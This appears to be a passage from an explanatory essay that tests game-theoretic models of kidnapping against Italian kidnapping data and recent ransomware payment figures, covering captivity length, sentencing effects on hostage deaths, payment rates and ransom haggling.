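Detotto and colleagues describe the kidnapper as choosing when to settle. Each day the family can raise a little more money, but the hostage may die or escape, the police may find the hideout, and the kidnapper pays for food and guards. Suppose a day's wait adds 5 to the ransom, costs the kidnapper 1 and has a 1 percent chance of losing him everything. If he would gain N by settling today, after allowing for the risk of punishment, then waiting one more day is worth 0.99(N + 5) − 1, which exceeds N only while N is below 395. If N starts at 100, he settles on about the 59th day.

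The data fit this account fairly well. On any given day, the captivity of a manager or business owner was less than half as likely to end as that of a doctor or accountant in private practice. Business owners tend to have their money in buildings and companies, which take time to sell. Captivity was also much longer when the family paid a ransom than when nobody did. The share of recent kidnappings that the police had solved made no measurable difference.

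After Italy made it compulsory in 1991 to freeze the assets of a victim's family, Sardinian kidnappings seem to have become either very short or very long. Detotto and colleagues report that the freeze led to significantly more kidnappings of four days or fewer, but their estimate of the effect is on the order of 10⁻⁴⁸, which is effectively zero. Only about 17 of the survivors were kidnapped after the change, so it remains unclear whether the freeze affected how long kidnappings lasted.

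A kidnapper may also wait because he doesn't know how much money the family has. According to Shortland's *The Price of a Life*, which studies insured cases, kidnappers release a hostage only once they think they have got all they can. Any family would say it had no money left, so the kidnapper can't rely on that claim. To convince him, the family has to do something a richer family would find hard, such as holding out while its relative suffers. A quick and generous offer can therefore lengthen the captivity by suggesting there is more to come.

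This strains relations between families and professional negotiators. The family may think it could buy an earlier release and that the negotiator is delaying to save the insurer money. Shortland says this is false, because a higher offer may not speed up the release. She also argues that very large ransoms lead to more kidnappings and more abuse of hostages.

### Heavier sentences and dead hostages

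In Selten's model, the penalty for murder doesn't affect the probability that the kidnapper loses his temper, but Italian data suggest that real kidnappers respond to that penalty. In *Evidence of marginal deterrence*, Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2015) studied kidnappings across Italy from 1960 to 2012, during which Parliament changed the penalties more than once. When Parliament raised the sentence for kidnapping, killing a hostage added less to the total punishment, and a larger share of kidnappings ended in death. That share fell again when Parliament later raised the penalties for murder.

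This matches the prediction from the witness example. Other things also changed in Italy over those fifty years, including the police and the criminal groups. But a single long-term trend can't explain why the death rate moved in one direction after the first change and in the opposite direction after the second.

Political kidnappers may respond to different incentives. Detotto and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Khusrav Gaibulloev and Todd Sandler, who found that terrorists were more likely to succeed in negotiations when they held more hostages and held them longer. Longer captivity may put pressure on a government, but terrorists may also hold hostages longer when a deal already looks likely. Jihadist groups have often murdered American hostages, so the survival rate among Sardinian farmers and businessmen is a poor guide to the danger that political hostages face.

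### What ransomware victims do

Ransomware attacks are far more common than kidnappings, and companies that deal with them publish new figures every few months. The attacker's threat doesn't depend on killing anyone, and he loses almost nothing by keeping the files locked if the victim refuses to pay. Ransomware is therefore good evidence of what victims will pay and whether they trust criminals to keep promises, but poor evidence of whether people carry out threats when doing so hurts themselves.

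Most ransomware victims now refuse to pay. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports estimates from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. TechRadar's *The end of ransomware?* gives figures from Coveware, which helps victims respond to extortion. Veeam has since bought Coveware, and Coveware by Veeam's *Cyber Extortion Review* continues the series. The security company Sophos surveys organisations directly, most recently in *The State of Ransomware 2026*.

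| Figures from | Period | Share of victims who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis, in Computing | 2022 | 78.9% |
| Chainalysis, in Computing | 2025 | 28.8% |
| Coveware, in TechRadar | July to September 2025 | 23% |
| Coveware by Veeam | October to December 2025 | 20% |
| Sophos | 2026 survey | 48% |

The Sophos figure is higher partly because it covers only organisations whose data the attackers managed to encrypt. Coveware also counts victims whose attackers only stole data and threatened to publish it, and just 19 percent of those victims paid in the third quarter of 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, the overall payment rate had reached another low, according to Coveware by Veeam's *Cyber Extortion Review* (2026).

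Computing reports little change in the attackers' total income, even though a smaller share of victims pay. The number of attacks they claimed rose by 50 percent in 2025, and the median payment rose more than fourfold, to nearly $60,000. An attacker who collects $150,000 from one victim in five earns as much per attack as one who collects $50,000 from three in five. Kidnappers can't sustain so many refusals, because each kidnapping takes weeks of work and may end in prison.

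Some gangs do demand lower ransoms. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes Akira, a gang that attacks many medium-sized companies cheaply, generally asks for less and gets paid more often than average. This fits Selten's result that victims pay moderate demands and resist excessive ones.

### Discounts and broken promises

Victims who pay usually haggle first. In the typical pattern Meurs and colleagues describe, the attacker names a price, the victim asks for a discount and the two exchange offers until they agree. Some gangs set the same price for everyone and don't negotiate, but this has become less common. Many attackers look up a company's revenue or search its stolen files for an insurance policy before they name a price. In the Dutch data, insured victims who paid handed over 2.8 times as much as uninsured ones, and ransoms were 5.5 times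 as large when the attacker had also stolen data.

The published figures aren't enough to work out the size of the usual discount. In the 2026 Sophos survey the median demand was $698,000, while SecureWorld's *The Evolution of Ransomware in 2026* (2026) gives the median payment as $769,000. The payment figure covers only victims who paid, and it may be higher because they faced larger demands than the rest. Measuring the discount would require comparing the first demand with the final payment in each case.

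Refusing to pay can be expensive. Attackers hit two large casino companies within days of each other in 2023. One reportedly paid $15 million, while the other refused and lost an estimated $100 million over ten days of disruption. According to Coveware by Veeam, executives still cite this years later as a reason to pay. But the company that paid may have had other losses too, and the one that refused might have lost much of the $100 million even if it had paid. Companies with good backups can lose less by refusing, and Meurs and colleagues found that backups were one of the main differences between victims who refused and those who paid.

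Paying for stolen data to be deleted is a much worse bargain than paying for a decryption key. A victim can test whether a key works but can't check that no copy of the data survives, and Coveware by Veeam knows of no payment that led to a verifiable deletion. That may be why victims of data theft alone pay less often than other victims.

A few of them still pay very large sums. In the second quarter of 2026 the average ransom rose 176 percent to about $1.9 million, while the median fell by half to $150,000. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) attributes the gap mainly to a handful of very large payments, many of them to the group Silent Ransom, which stole confidential records from law firms. For a firm whose business depends on keeping secrets, W may be so large that even a small reduction in the risk of publication is worth millions.

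### How the predictions fare

Most hostages survive, but this doesn't help us choose between the three-move game and Selten's, because nobody dies in equilibrium in either. Payment is a better test. In the three-move game, families never pay, but families in Sardinia paid for about three-quarters of the hostages who survived. Selten was right that a family may pay a kidnapper who would rather not kill, although some of the Sardinian families may have faced kidnappers who wanted to kill.

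Selten wrongly predicts that nobody dies and that the family pays the first demand in full. Both predictions follow from his assumption that the kidnapper knows exactly how much the family values the hostage and how much it can pay, which real kidnappers often have to guess.

Haggling also requires a kidnapper who can lower his demand, which the kidnapper in Selten's model can't do. A real kidnapper can open at 1,000, see how the family responds and come down over several weeks. A high first demand therefore hurts him much less than it would in the model, and the family has good reason not to treat it as final.
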